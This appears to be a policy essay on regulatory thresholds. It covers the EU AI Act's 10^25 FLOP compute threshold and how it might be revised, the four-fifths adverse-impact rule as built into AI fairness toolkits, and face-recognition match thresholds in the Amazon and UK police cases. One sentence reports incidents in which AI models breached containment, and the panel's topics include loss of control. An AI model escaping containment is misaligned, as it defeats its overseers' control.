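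In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that officials turn to strict numerical rules for political reasons, when they are distrusted by outsiders and too weak to insist on their own judgement. One of his main cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and flood defences. Railways, electricity companies and rival agencies kept challenging its projects, and the Corps responded by increasingly standardising its calculations of costs and benefits. British actuaries in the 1850s had more standing. When Parliament considered fixed rules for judging whether insurance companies were sound, they maintained that such judgements needed expert discretion, and largely got their way.

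Porter calls quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide", and this fits the AI Act quite well. An official who exempted one company but not its rival on personal judgement would face accusations of favouritism, whereas one who applies the 10^25 FLOP threshold can point to Article 51. The number protects the official equally well whether its derivation is good or bad, which may help explain why the lack of a published derivation has done so little to weaken its authority. AI companies are more like the actuaries Porter describes, since they prefer to state capability thresholds in words and leave the final decision to their own experts. It is unclear whether the public will trust them as much.

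### The case for authority

There is a good reason to treat a provisional number as settled. A threshold that nobody can contest treats all developers the same, whereas if everyone could reopen every number, the companies with the most lawyers would benefit most. Suppose assembling the evidence for one hearing costs €500,000. That is 5% of the budget of a developer that spends €10 million on a model, but 0.05% for one that spends €1 billion.

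Case-by-case decisions would also give companies a reason to lobby again with every new model. If ten developers each released three models a year, there would be 30 negotiations a year, mostly out of public view because the files contain trade secrets. Lobbyists can also try to influence a general threshold, but only when the rule is written or revised, and the result is public. For instance, the Commission held a month of public consultation on its guidelines, then raised the lower threshold tenfold and published its reason.

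The regulator may not have good enough evidence to judge each model individually. The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran reports that in the draft guidelines the AI Office considered benchmarks "too immature" to be reliable criteria for deciding which models are general-purpose. Benchmark results are also the main evidence the Commission asks for when a developer wants to rebut the 10^25 presumption. A skilled advocate could use such evidence to make a plausible case for exempting almost any model, so it makes sense to demand a strong argument before granting an exception.

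These reasons justify a binding number best when there is a formal way to contest it. If the Commission intends to reject a developer's arguments, the developer gets a draft of the decision in advance, a chance to respond and access to the Commission's file. The final decision must include reasons. Someone affected by a software default or a clause copied from an old tender usually has none of these rights, and often can't find out who chose the number.

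## How often are legal thresholds revised, and what holds revision up?

A developer can argue for an exception to the EU's threshold for one model, but only the European Commission or the legislators can change it for all models. Neither had done so by late November 2026, when the Commission's online text of Article 51 still listed the threshold as 10^25 FLOP, the figure legislators agreed on in December 2023. Experts and national governments had asked for an update, and the Commission's spokesman had said that the number should change over time. But the law sets no deadline for changing it, and the people who want a new number disagree about whether it should be higher or lower.

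### Who has to review the number

Under Article 51(3), the Commission must amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, but the Commission decides when an amendment is necessary. It would make the change through a delegated act, a measure that changes or adds to details of an EU law under powers the law gives the Commission.

The European Commission's *Article 97* requires the Commission to consult experts from every member state before adopting an act, and then to notify the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments. Either can block the act by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. A change adopted on 1 December 2026 would therefore take effect in March 2027, or in June if either extended the period, unless both agreed earlier not to object. At the four- to fivefold yearly growth that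 Erben and colleagues report, the largest training runs would grow by 40% to 50% in three months and at least double in six, so the new threshold would already be somewhat out of date when it took effect.

The Commission's power to change the threshold lasts five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Nine months before the five years end, around the start of November 2028, the Commission must report on its delegated powers under the Act, but it doesn't have to address whether 10^25 is still the right number.

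California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend every year whether to update the law's definitions, including the threshold of 10^26 operations, but only the legislature can change them. New York's threshold is also in a statute, so changing it presumably takes a vote there too. South Korea set its threshold by decree, which a government can normally amend without going back to parliament.

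Article 51(3) gives the Commission only part of the freedom that Bommasani and colleagues want regulators to have. The Commission can amend the thresholds and add benchmarks and other indicators, but it probably can't drop training compute without new legislation.

### Two years of discussion in Brussels

The Commission began to discuss a change in public after DeepSeek attracted worldwide attention in January 2025 with models it claimed to have built at a fraction of the usual cost. Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* quotes a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, as saying that the threshold "should be adjusted over time". He said that many models had probably passed it and that DeepSeek had shown a developer could reach the frontier with less compute. The first point is a reason to raise the threshold, but the second is a reason to lower it. Out-Law pointed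 out that raising it would fit the Commission's promise to cut red tape, which followed criticism of EU technology rules from the US government and Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank.

In their study for the JRC, Erben and colleagues favored raising the AI Act's compute threshold to 10^26 FLOP and recommended that the authority enforcing the Act review it twice a year with technical experts. Each review would look at how many models the threshold covers, how much more capable recent models have become, and how far developers have reduced the compute they need.

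Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* in July 2025 that France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief the member states on 18 September. It preferred to keep the update separate from its wider reform of EU digital rules because it could change the threshold on its own.

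In February 2026, an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, with procedures for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models at the top, according to LexisNexis. The Commission gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, which seem to be the main alternative to compute for deciding which models the extra duties cover. Postponing them makes the compute threshold more important. Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update.

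The wider reform, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), came into force on 27 July and amended the AI Act for the first time. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems but kept the duties for general-purpose models on schedule, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains. It also amended Article 97 to give the Commission some new powers, but did not change the threshold in Article 51.

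Legislators did use the Omnibus to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Its preamble cites "technological and societal developments" since the Act was adopted, a reason that would have applied equally to the compute threshold. Legislators can revise a two-year-old rule quickly when they agree on how to change it. They probably agreed on the ban, and not on the threshold, because the harm from such images was obvious and almost nobody defended the systems that made them.

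In June 2026 the Commission also appointed a scientific panel of independent experts to advise on enforcing the rules for general-purpose models. The panel would be well placed to review the threshold, but it has had more urgent work. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that members helped write questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models had breached containment. On 23 November they discussed their first work on model evaluations, cyberattacks, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. The Commission didn't list the compute threshold among the topics, although members could propose others. These priorities seem reasonable, but without a deadline, a review of the threshold can be postponed whenever more urgent work comes up.

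### How many models exceed 10^25

Nobody seems to have published a complete count of models at or above 10^25 FLOP for the end of 2026. Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed ones, apparently in mid-2025, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by GovAI, forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. If the number grows at a steady percentage rate between those figures, it should be about 55 to 85 now. This interpolation is rough because the two sources may count differently, but it fits Bertuzzi's report that tens of models would pass the threshold within months.

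The true number could be higher, because developers don't disclose every model and often don't publish their training compute. But the list also includes models that their developers have replaced, and some that may never have been on sale in the EU. Forecasts made at the time of the JRC study were very uncertain. Erben and colleagues give a range of 25 to about 2,000 models for dates between August 2025 and August 2026.

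The 10^26 threshold that Erben and colleagues themselves recommend is becoming outdated in the same way. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 was the first model to pass it, in February 2025, and projected that about 30 models would have done so by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. If 10^26 picked out the ten or twenty most advanced models in mid-2025, as Erben and colleagues intended, the threshold would need to be close to 10^27 by the end of 2026 to keep the same position relative to the frontier.

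### Reasons to lower it and reasons to raise it

The strongest reason to lower the threshold is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. A regulator who wants to cover every model above a certain level of ability has to lower it each year, or newer models with that ability will fall below the threshold.

There are two main reasons to raise a threshold. First, regulators have limited staff, so covering more models leaves less time for each. Second, society adapts. For example, a model that finds flaws in software is most dangerous when it first appears, and becomes less so once companies have used similar models to find and repair those flaws.

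The adaptation argument works better for some risks than others. A company can often patch software within days, but a health service can't protect a population from a new pathogen that quickly. Since one threshold covers all systemic risks, raising it because defenders have caught up with cyberattacks would also exempt models whose biological risks are as high as before.

A shortage of staff is also a weaker reason to raise the threshold than it seems, because the Commission can evaluate models above the threshold but doesn't have to evaluate all of them. Most of the work falls on developers, who have to test their own models and report serious incidents whether or not the AI Office inspects them. Officials do have to process notifications and answer requests for exemptions, and a longer list of models adds to that work. But a regulator with too many models could inspect a smaller share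 of them instead of raising the threshold.

The wording of the Act doesn't settle whether the threshold should be raised or lowered. Article 51(3) gives "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" as examples of reasons for a change. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but better hardware is more naturally a reason to raise it, because cheaper computation lets more developers exceed a fixed number. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities also supports raising it, since it compares each model with the most advanced ones, which use more compute every year. But systemic risk also concerns effects on public health, safety and fundamental rights, and a model can still have those effects after a competitor builds a stronger one.

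### Two rules and their results

The gap between these positions is very large in numbers. Suppose that developers need only a third as much compute each year to reach the same level of ability. To keep covering models as capable as one trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2023, the threshold in 2026 would have to be

10^25 / 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^23

Now suppose that the regulator wants to follow the frontier and sets the threshold one order of magnitude below the largest known training run, an option that Erben and colleagues discuss. If that run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be

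5 × 10^26 / 10 = 5 × 10^25

The second result is 135 times the first. The threefold yearly gain in efficiency and the size of the largest run are both assumptions, but the disagreement doesn't depend on their exact values. A twofold gain would make the ratio 40, and a fourfold gain would make it 320.

| What the regulator wants | Threshold in 2026 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| The same level of ability as in 2023 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
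| No change | 10^25 |
| One order of magnitude below the largest run | 5 × 10^25 |
| The JRC study's recommendation of 2025 | 10^26 |
| The same share of the largest run as in 2023 | 2 × 10^26 |

The last row assumes that GPT-4 took about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the middle estimate from the earlier section on compute thresholds. On that assumption, the EU's threshold was 40% of the largest known run. A rule that set the threshold one order of magnitude below the largest run would have put it at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 2023, which is stricter than the threshold legislators originally chose. Today, however, the same rule gives a higher threshold than current law.

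The constant-ability rule has some strange results. One of the eight models the Commission used to define "general-purpose" had a billion parameters and was trained with about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At a threshold of 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, the Act would presume that this small model posed systemic risk. If the rule stayed in place, the threshold would fall below 10^23 FLOP after a little over four years, and practically every general-purpose model would be above it. Yearly efficiency gains are averages from well-designed training runs, so they don't mean that every small model trained in 2026 can match GPT-4.

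A lower threshold would also cover models trained before the improvements. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP in 2022 would be above the new threshold but much less capable than the models the regulator wanted to include. Erben and colleagues point out that a lower threshold might therefore need an extra condition on training date. They would lower the threshold only as a last resort and rely on other powers to deal with capable models trained with little compute. The Commission already has the power to designate a model below the threshold.

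A more basic problem is that holding ability at its 2023 level only makes sense if models became dangerous at that level, and Erben and colleagues doubt that they did. Suppose the danger begins with the ability of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2025. With a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, the right threshold would be 3.3 × 10^25 in 2026 and 1.1 × 10^25 in 2027. A regulator acting on this view would have raised the threshold tenfold in 2025, then lowered it almost to its present value within two years. If the Commission leaves the threshold unchanged, it may therefore end up close to the right value for that purpose, even though it has not calculated that value.

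Better data on efficiency would help, but collecting it is expensive. To measure how much an improvement saves, researchers have to train models with and without it, and Erben and colleagues consider the cost prohibitive at the largest scales. They ask whether enforcement authorities could fund a few targeted experiments. Even perfect data would solve only the problem in the first row of the table. Someone would still have to decide whether the Act is meant to cover a fixed level of ability or each year's leading models.

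### Automatic adjustment

A legislature could avoid repeated arguments over a threshold by writing a formula into the law. The simplest example of such a dynamic threshold is one set an order of magnitude below the largest training run. No committee has to update it, and nobody has to lobby for each change.

The formula would give developers some control over one another's duties. If the largest known run is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is 5 × 10^25, and a model trained with 6 × 10^25 is above it. If another company then announces a run of 10^27, the threshold rises to 10^26 and the first model loses its extra duties, even though it has not changed. Companies would have a reason to publicise or hide large runs, depending on which threshold they preferred. Erben and colleagues suggest using the overall trend in frontier compute instead of a single run, which would make the threshold harder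 to manipulate.

The research group Epoch AI already uses a definition of "frontier model" that avoids part of this problem. A model qualifies if it was among the top five by training compute when it was released. The compute needed to qualify rises as developers train larger models, but a model that qualified keeps its status. A law could similarly base a developer's duties for each model on the threshold in force when the model was released, with a separate procedure for ending those duties once the model is no longer a concern.

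A formula can also be wrong for years without anyone noticing. Suppose a law set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP in January 2027 and doubled it every six months, to match the recent fourfold yearly growth in training compute. If growth then slowed to twofold a year, the largest training run would go from 5 × 10^26 to 4 × 10^27 FLOP in three years, while the threshold would reach 6.4 × 10^27 and no longer cover any model. And if developers improved their models mainly through post-training that uses little compute, a rising threshold would exempt more models even as they became more capable.

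### Scheduled reviews and expiry dates

A scheduled review leaves the decision to people but requires them to make it regularly. Erben and colleagues recommend two reviews a year in their summary, together with continuous monitoring. They calculate that a threshold meant to last six months should allow for a doubling of training compute in that time. Under the present Article 97 procedure, however, Parliament or the Council can take up to six months to consider a change. If either took the full period, the next review would be due when the result of the last one took effect, so one review a year would be more realistic.

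Developers could also exploit a known schedule by delaying the release of a model slightly above the threshold until after a review that they expect to raise it. In the main part of their study, Erben and colleagues tentatively favour ongoing assessment by a permanent expert body, which could act whenever the evidence required it and would build up technical knowledge over time.

The EU already has something close to this kind of ongoing assessment. The Commission can act "when necessary", and Regnier said in 2025 that it was always monitoring developments, but no change has followed. Erben and colleagues had in mind a body with enough expertise and staff, whereas the scientific panel has existed only since June 2026. Even so, the experience so far suggests that ongoing assessment needs at least one fixed date on which the regulator must publish a decision, even if it keeps the old number.

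A deadline doesn't guarantee a result either. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline for the standards on high-risk systems and a second one in August. The first of these standards appeared only in October 2026. Reviewing one number is a much smaller task, but it can fail for the same reasons, such as experts disagreeing or having other work.

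An expiry date puts more pressure on the people who have to agree on a new threshold, because the old one stops applying if they do nothing. The effect depends mostly on what replaces it. If the 10^25 threshold expired and left no presumption, the companies above it would gain from a deadlock, and governments that wanted lighter rules would have little reason to compromise. If a much lower threshold took over automatically, the same companies would want a quick agreement. Under the present law, the old threshold continues to apply. As more models pass it, the rule covers more of the market, so delay works against France and Germany and in favour of those who want broad coverage.

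The Commission's delegated powers formally expire after five years, but they renew automatically unless somebody objects. An expiry date like this can be a weak check, because the powers can easily continue without anyone reviewing how the Commission has used them.

### The case for leaving the number alone

Companies can plan more easily around a fixed rule, even if everyone considers it imperfect. During the Omnibus negotiations, member states discussed when the postponed rules for high-risk systems should start. In the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), Ireland called fixed and predictable extensions "essential to provide legal certainty", and Denmark also supported definite dates. As Legal 500 notes, the legislators chose fixed dates and didn't link them to the publication of the missing standards. The same preference would count against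 a compute threshold that changes with another developer's training run.

But those fixed dates replaced earlier ones. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus that postponed them came into force only six days before that. A company that had prepared on time had paid for work it didn't yet need. Legislators who keep a rule unchanged for too long may have to change it in a hurry, which is worse for planning than a series of small changes announced in advance.

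Keeping the threshold at 10^25 also has limited drawbacks, because the Act allows exceptions for models on either side of it. Erben and colleagues accept that the threshold doesn't need to be perfect, since the Commission can also designate models below it. These exceptions work well for a few unusual models. But if most of the 55 to 85 models above the threshold no longer belong there, the Commission would have to repeat much the same argument dozens of times. Changing the threshold through one delegated act would be less work for everyone.

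Regulators can change a threshold and keep most of the benefits of stability. A training run typically takes two to six months, so Erben and colleagues suggest publishing the range in which the threshold is likely to move, to help developers plan ahead. They also discuss a minimum period between changes and an emergency procedure for sudden breakthroughs. The Commission could, for example, announce each new threshold a year before it takes effect and apply it only to models whose training starts after that date. Developers would then know their duties before committing money to a training run, and the Commission would have to explain its choice publicly.

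## What goes wrong when a default is applied without its assumptions?

Even an up-to-date threshold can mislead people who use it for a purpose its creators never considered. Whoever sets a number makes assumptions about how many cases people will compare, what will happen to those on the wrong side of it and how bad each kind of mistake would be. Other people can easily copy the number without the assumptions. This has happened with two well-documented defaults that are older than the rules on advanced AI. One is the four-fifths rule, which US agencies wrote to spot possible discrimination in hiring and programmers later built into tests for AI systems. The other is the match threshold in face recognition, which determines when software reports that two photographs show the same person.

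### A rule of thumb from 1978

A hiring test has a disparate impact, or adverse impact, if it rejects far more people of one race or sex than another. US law can hold an employer responsible for such a test, even if the employer meant no harm, unless the test is relevant to the job. The agencies that enforced the law needed a quick way to decide which employers to examine. On 25 August 1978, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the main US agency against job discrimination, and three other federal bodies published guidelines in *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*.

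The four-fifths rule, section 1607.4(D) in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), compares selection rates, the share of applicants that an employer selects from each race, sex or ethnic group. Federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. If an employer hires 60% of the men who apply and 45% of the women, the impact ratio is 45 / 60 = 0.75, and the employer fails the test.

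A committee advising California's fair employment agency settled on the 80% figure in the early 1970s, reportedly as a compromise between members who wanted 70% and others who wanted 90%.

The federal agencies attached conditions to the rule. A ratio above 0.8 can still count as adverse impact if the difference is both statistically and practically significant. A ratio below 0.8 may not count if the numbers are small and the difference isn't statistically significant, or if a special recruitment drive brought in an unusual group of applicants. The agencies would also examine the whole hiring process first, from application to job offer, and usually examine single steps only if the whole process showed adverse impact.

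In 1979 the agencies added questions and answers, which the EEOC reproduces in *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines*. These describe the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb for directing the agencies' attention to serious differences, not a legal definition of discrimination. In one example, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants (20%) and 3 of 20 black applicants (15%). The ratio is 0.75, below the four-fifths threshold, but the agencies wouldn't infer adverse impact from it. If the employer had hired one more black applicant and one fewer white applicant, the black rate would have been higher than the white rate (20% against 18.75%).

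An employer that fails the rule can still defend its test by showing that the test is relevant to the job. The rule was therefore meant to start an investigation, and most of the legal argument would come later.

### Three results that need a second look

The conditions matter because the ratio alone can give odd answers, as in these invented cases.

| | Group A hired | Group B hired | Impact ratio | Result |
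|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small employer | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.71 | Fails |
| Large employer | 4,860 of 10,000 | 6,000 of 10,000 | 0.81 | Passes |
| Employer that hires nearly everyone | 95% | 99% | 0.96 | Passes |

The small employer fails because of two people. If it had picked 12 of the 20 applicants at random, it would still have failed about 65% of the time, because only an exact six-six split passes. With 100 applicants in each group and the same overall hiring rate, a random draw would fail about 6% of the time, and with 1,000 in each group almost never. The rule works fairly well for a company with hundreds of applicants but is nearly useless for one with 20.

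The large employer has the opposite problem. It hired 1,140 fewer people from group A than from group B, a gap of about 16 standard errors, which is too large to be due to chance. A user who checks only whether the ratio is above 0.8 would not investigate further, but under the agencies' conditions this employer could still have to explain the gap.

In the third case, the employer rejects 5% of group A and 1% of group B, a fivefold difference. The rule compares success rates, so when nearly everyone succeeds, the ratio stays close to 1 even if one group fails several times as often as the other. This weakness is minor in hiring, where most applicants usually fail, but serious for AI systems that block or flag a small share of people. If a bank's fraud detector wrongly froze the accounts of 5% of one group and 1% of another, the rule would compare 95% with 99%, and the detector would pass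 easily.

### How the rule became a software setting

Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, describe how researchers in responsible AI turned a rule from discrimination law into a "disparate impact metric". They object that the metric is named after the whole of disparate impact law, when the four-fifths rule is only one part of it. They also surveyed popular fairness toolkits, the free software that developers use to check models for bias, and found that coding the rule into these toolkits had spread the problem. Aequitas, a University of Chicago toolkit, by default treats a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as fair, and applies the same range to error rates.

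Watkins and colleagues worry most that toolkits turn 0.8 into a target for models, whereas in 1978 a low ratio gave an agency a reason to ask questions. A developer whose model scores 0.78 may adjust it until it scores 0.81. In hiring, that could be illegal, because the same US law forbids employers to adjust test scores by race or sex. A high score may also reassure a developer whose model has a disparity that the agencies would have questioned.

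Toolkits also tend to test one model at a time, while the agencies looked first at the whole hiring process. Suppose a company uses one program to sort CVs, then another to score a video interview and a third to mark a skills test, and each has an impact ratio of 0.85. Each program passes, so no supplier would see a problem in an audit of its own product. But the ratio for the whole process is 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.61, which is well below the threshold.

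New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers to report impact ratios but sets no threshold for them. Employers that use automated tools to screen candidates must have an independent auditor calculate the ratios by sex, race and combinations of the two every year, and must publish a summary. The law doesn't require an employer to stop using a tool with a low ratio. It doesn't require a test of statistical significance either, though the summary must include the number of people in each group, so a reader who knows some statistics can run one. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. A reader who wants to know whether a ratio of 0.78 is bad will probably use the four-fifths rule, since it is the only well-known threshold for such ratios.

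When a tool scores candidates but leaves the cut-off to the employer, the city compares the share of each group that scores above the median of all candidates. This can hide a larger gap near the top. If two equally large groups have bell-shaped scores whose averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation, about 54% of the first group and 46% of the second score above the overall median, a ratio of 0.85. But if the employer interviews only the top tenth, it will interview 11.7% of the first group and 8.3% of the second, and the ratio falls to 0.70. An accurate audit would still miss this larger gap because it uses the median instead of the employer's cut-off.

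There is a good case for using the rule as a first screen. The 1979 answers explain that a significance test can easily miss a large, real difference when an employer hires few people, whereas anyone can work out a ratio. When the numbers are very large, as they often are for AI tools, a significance test can detect even very small differences. If a tool accepts 50% of 100,000 people in one group and 49% of 100,000 in another, the gap is more than four standard errors, but the ratio is 0.98 and few people would consider it the most urgent case of discrimination. An auditor therefore needs the ratio to see how large a difference is and a significance test to see whether chance could explain it. In cases like the fraud detector, the auditor also needs the ratio of rejections.

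### The rule's legal standing in 2026

The four-fifths rule has never bound the courts, which often rely on significance tests instead. EEOC (2026) notes in its regulatory plan that the main law against job discrimination lets the agency issue binding regulations only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, and the EEOC later put the Guidelines on its list of rules to rescind.

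In July 2026, the National Law Review reported that the agency had not yet issued a final rule but planned a final decision for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. The law firm Ogletree Deakins points out that such a plan is a statement of intent and doesn't change the law. Seyfarth, another law firm, reports that the EEOC's chair has also cited a recent Justice Department opinion on the Guidelines and expects the Commission to address the issues it raises in a future proposal.

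Rescission would have a limited legal effect. The EEOC says it wouldn't affect how other agencies interpret and apply the Guidelines, and the Labor Department's copy was still in force in June 2026, according to eCFR's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*. The ban on disparate impact is in a statute that only Congress can repeal. The toolkits would also keep their setting of 0.8. Programmers copied that number without its conditions, which would become even harder to find if the agencies withdrew the text.

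### Similarity scores and two kinds of error

Face-recognition software converts each photograph into a list of numbers and calculates how similar two lists are. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, the operator sets a threshold and the software disregards any pair that scores below it. A similarity score of 80% is a point on a scale designed by the software's developer, not an 80% chance that the two photographs show the same person. A threshold of 80% may therefore be much stricter or looser in another product.

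When police search a database for an unknown face, two things can go wrong. National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test by the UK's national measurement institute, defines a rate for each:

- The true positive identification rate is the share of searches that return the right person, out of all searches for people who are in the database. The rest are misses.
- The false positive identification rate is the share of searches that return somebody above the threshold, out of all searches for people who aren't in the database.

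Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases misses. The false positive rate also depends on the size of the database, since every extra photograph is another chance of a lookalike. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that one system made one false match in 57,000 with 1,800 photographs on the watchlist, and one in 5,700 with 18,000 photographs. A threshold that is safe for a small watchlist can therefore be unsafe for a large one.

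### Amazon's default of 80%

In July 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaign group, tested Rekognition, a face-recognition service that Amazon sold to businesses and police. The ACLU built a database of 25,000 publicly available arrest photographs and searched it for all 535 members of Congress, leaving the threshold at its default of 80%. *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) reported that the software wrongly identified 28 of them as people who had been arrested, a false positive rate of about 5%.

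Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the wrong setting. In a company post quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018), it said an 80% confidence threshold was a good default for a broad range of general uses but not for public safety. A spokesperson quoted in Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) described 80% as acceptable for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals" and other social media uses.

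Amazon's advice on what confidence threshold police should use was inconsistent. *About Face*, by POGO, which monitors the US government, found that a spokesperson had recommended "at least 95% or higher" to one news site, while a company blog post on the same day told police to use no less than 99%. According to BGR's *Amazon's Response To Its Mugshot AI Labeling Congressmen As Criminals* (2018), Amazon claimed that false matches dropped to zero at 99%. Even if that is right, zero errors in 535 searches is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 0.6%. A police force would also need to know how many genuine matches it would lose at 99%, which the false-match rate doesn't measure.

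Amazon was right that the harm from a false match depends on the use. If a photo app puts the wrong name on a holiday picture, the user corrects it, but a false match with an arrest photograph could send the police to someone's home. An expert quoted by Route Fifty argued that setting the threshold appropriately is always up to the user. A supplier can't know every customer's purpose, but it knows far better than a police officer what its scores mean. Amazon could have made customers choose a threshold before their first search, or asked what the search was for and suggested one.

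The risk of a false match also depends on the size of the database. If each comparison carried the same small risk, the 80% threshold would have produced false matches for about 42% of Congress with 250,000 arrest photographs instead of 25,000. The advice to use 99% also ignores database size. AWS, Amazon's computing division, still recommends 99% where accuracy matters, with police work as an example, although Amazon suspended police use of the service in 2020. Its service card, *Rekognition face matching*, gives the better advice to test the software on one's own images for each use.

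### The police database in Britain

British police can use software from the German company Cognitec to search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. They make around 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The Home Office, which is responsible for policing in England and Wales, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test the software.

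The National Physical Laboratory photographed 401 volunteers, mostly from agencies for actors and extras, and mixed their pictures with about 180,000 real custody photographs. It then ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who weren't.

| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
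| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate for Black women was nearly 100 times the rate for white women, which was 0.1%. That multiple is very imprecise because the standard error for white women is as large as the rate itself, which suggests that all their false matches came from one volunteer. The direction of the difference is much more certain, since the gaps between white people and the other two groups were far too large to be due to chance.

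The four-fifths rule would have missed all this. At a match threshold of 0.80, 94.5% of searches for Black people and 99.96% of searches for white people correctly returned nobody. The ratio of those rates is 0.95, above the rule's minimum of 0.80, so a toolkit that counted "no false match" as the favourable outcome would have passed the software.

A match is also more likely to be wrong for some groups than for others. Suppose the software runs 1,000 searches for Black women, 100 of whom are in the database. At a threshold of 0.80 and with the test's error rates, it would find about 99 of the 100 and return false matches in about 89 of the other 900 searches. Nearly half the searches that returned a match would have identified the wrong person. For white women, about 99 would be right and one wrong. An officer who sees only that the score is above the threshold can't tell these two cases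 apart.

A higher threshold doesn't remove every difference between racial groups. At 0.90, there were no false positives in any group, but the software found 98% of the Asian volunteers, 91% of the white ones and 87% of the Black ones. The remaining errors are misses, so the groups now differ in how often they escape identification. For people in the database who have done nothing wrong, a miss is clearly better than a false match.

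### The threshold goes up and down again

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, that police leaders learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) ordered a higher threshold, at which the bias was much smaller. NPCC documents show that the share of searches with a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the NPCC reversed the order the month after issuing it.

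Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, which summarises a 2026 report by the police inspectorate, gives slightly different dates. In that account, the NPCC told chief constables about the increase in November 2024 and lowered the threshold again later that month. In both accounts, operational complaints caused the reversal.

A fall from 56% to 14% would remove potential matches from about 10,500 searches a month, so the forces' objection is understandable, but the figure doesn't show how many of those matches were correct. In the laboratory test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only seven percentage points of true matches. If the same were true of real searches, nearly all the lost leads would have been false. It probably isn't, because a blurred image from a security camera will score lower than a volunteer's selfie, even when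 the match is right. The National Physical Laboratory itself warns that users may need to adjust the threshold to the quality of their images. To settle the argument, the police would have had to follow up a sample of the lost matches and count how many led to the right person, and there is no sign that they did. According to Biometric Update, the inspectors found that forces generally couldn't show that face searches had improved their performance.

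The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. But in the official summary, the Home Office states that, at the operational threshold, the software returns the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, this rate is 99.0% at a threshold of 0.80 and 97.4% at 0.85. If the Home Office was referring to these results, the police threshold is probably about 0.80 or lower, where the false positive rate for Black women is at least 9.9%.

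According to the same summary, the software is more likely to wrongly include some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". This wording understates the problem, because at 0.80 the laboratory found significantly higher false positive rates for women, Asian and Black people, and people under 42.

The official defence of the lower threshold is that a trained operator looks at every potential match, an investigating officer checks it again, and the police treat the result as intelligence that needs support from other evidence. This is a serious argument for a lower threshold than a fully automatic system could use. If an officer can dismiss a wrong face in seconds, a false match does little harm, whereas a miss could leave a violent crime unsolved.

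The argument depends on how well the review works, which the laboratory didn't test. According to Biometric Update, the inspectors found that investigators did not always look for supporting evidence before they acted. A match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identity, but roughly a third of users in a Home Office survey were wrong or unsure about this. Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but the inspectors couldn't establish with certainty whether the bias had contributed to any. In its summary, *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, HMICFRS calls for more work to reduce the risk.

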